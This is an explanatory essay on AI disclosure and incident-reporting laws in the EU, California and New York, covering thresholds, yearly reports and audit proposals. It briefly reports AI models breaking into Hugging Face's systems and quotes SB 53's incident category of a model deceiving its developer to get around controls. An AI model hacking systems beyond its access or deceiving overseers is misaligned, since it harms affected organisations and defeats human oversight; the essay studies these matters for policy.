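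Ho had already criticised the grades themselves in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. In New York, a good score barely predicted how clean a restaurant would be later. (Ho now sits on the advisory board of the transparency index.)

The critics didn't show that disclosure is useless. Inspection scores in Los Angeles may have risen because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors graded more leniently, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Researchers could test the claim against hospital records because neither restaurants nor inspectors produced them. Safety figures that AI companies publish by law would need a similar outside check.

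### What the AI laws require

The main AI disclosure rules in the EU, California and New York differ mostly in who receives the information.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they report, and to whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No regular publication |
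| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Serious incidents, to national authorities, normally within 15 days | No regular publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of any general-purpose model | A summary of training content, to the public | The whole summary |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Perhaps a yearly summary of incidents |
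| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents, to a state office, within 72 hours | Companies' safety protocols and the office's yearly report |

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine companies that break them. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

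The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different bodies, and that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them. A failure that involves both a large model and a hiring tool built on it could therefore appear in two official records, or in none if each company thinks the other is responsible.

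Of these rules, only the EU's training summary requirement gives the public source disclosure in the sense used here. The Commission's template requires developers to name their main public datasets and the web domains they took the most content from, and to disclose whether they used data from their own users. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025. The summary is still coarse. Developers can give the amount of text as a range, and one range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They also don't have to describe who judged the answers in their preference data, or how.

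### California's threshold and its yearly report

SB 53 also requires large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and to summarise their tests for catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model. The full text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, sets a high bar for incidents. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

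- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

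OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law probably doesn't cover Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents either, since none is known to have injured anyone.

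Outsiders can't easily tell which models the law covers, either. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but in the transparency index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power their final training run used. The developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether people outside a company can verify that the law applies to it.

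Mengesha and colleagues write that California has no public disclosure requirement for incidents. This is correct for individual reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, but it is less clear for totals. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, but the law doesn't require it to publish the report. By contrast, a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes a requirement that the Attorney General "publish" a yearly summary.

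The public will probably see the report anyway. California keeps an online list of the reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature, and the entry for the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* has a space for a link. The first report is due on 1 January, so none has been posted yet.

Even a published report may be hard to use. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the law doesn't require it to break the total down by type or include any measure of exposure. Because the law covers only a handful of developers, a detailed breakdown could identify the company involved. A total of zero, which is quite likely given the definition, could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody noticed, or that every incident fell below the threshold. The office could make a zero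 more informative by also publishing how many reports it received and rejected, and how many companies it believes the law covers. The format also matters outside the state because other governments are watching how California carries out the law, a theme of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

### Proposals for independent audits

The same draft of SB 53 would have required developers to have outside firms audit them every year, starting in 2030 to give enough auditors time to enter the business, but the final law dropped this requirement. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Large developers now have to describe how they use outside evaluators and summarise how involved those evaluators were, but a company that barely used any could comply by saying so.

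The hacking incidents have revived the debate. In August 2026, OpenAI itself called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state set out next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, describes a new bill that followed on 7 December.

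*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from the lowest, an audit of limited length, to the highest, continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditor. Grading audits this way would help readers, who may now hear only that outsiders "reviewed" a model. That could mean a year inside the company or a week with a test account.

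Companies' objection to the cost is weak if the duty applies only to large developers. Even a $5 million audit would cost any company above California's $500 million threshold less than 1% of its revenue. The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason to go slowly. The shortage also makes it harder to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, a safeguard that was very important in Gujarat.

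Trade secrets are a reason to withhold information from the public, but not from an auditor. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents if they describe and justify each redaction where possible and keep the full version for five years. Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether the redactions are justified, but an auditor could read the full versions and report on this.

Liability is the hardest objection to answer, because fear of lawsuits keeps companies from volunteering incident reports and may also discourage them from looking closely for incidents. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries and found that systems rarely both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them. People have a reason not to file a report that can lead to a fine.

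Aviation handles this with separate systems. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA, which can't punish them, runs the agency's voluntary reporting system. NASA can guarantee reporters anonymity, and they get some protection from liability. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need more than one system too. A regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm, while a body with no power to fine anyone collects reports of near misses. Lawmakers would have to word any protection carefully so that companies don't suffer for filing a report but also can't hide evidence from victims by putting it in one.

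Comparing reports from several channels can also show how much each one misses. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, which estimated that 91% of collisions with commercial aircraft reached the aviation agency's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. No AI incident database has a comparable estimate of the share of incidents it captures.

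### Which signals the laws cover

| Signal | Closest legal duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rankings | None of these rules | Everything about customers, free traffic and exclusions |
| Vote leaderboards | None of these rules | Private tests, voters and sampling |
| Incident counts | Reports to regulators in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York | Most harms, nearly all individual reports, and exposure |
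| Companies' safety rates | Published summaries of catastrophic risk tests in California | Error rates, and everyday harms such as bad advice to users in distress |
| Preference data | The EU's summary of training content | Raters, instructions, disagreement and weights |

The two blanks at the top are there because these laws apply to companies that develop or supply AI systems, while OpenRouter and Arena mostly measure other companies' models. California requires a developer to publish its safety framework, but neither the developer nor Arena has to disclose how many versions the developer tested before one reached the top of the leaderboard.

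SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Of the California rules, this comes closest to requiring that published figures be true. It would not normally cover a misleading figure on how often a chatbot mishandles conversations about suicide, which would instead fall under general consumer protection law.
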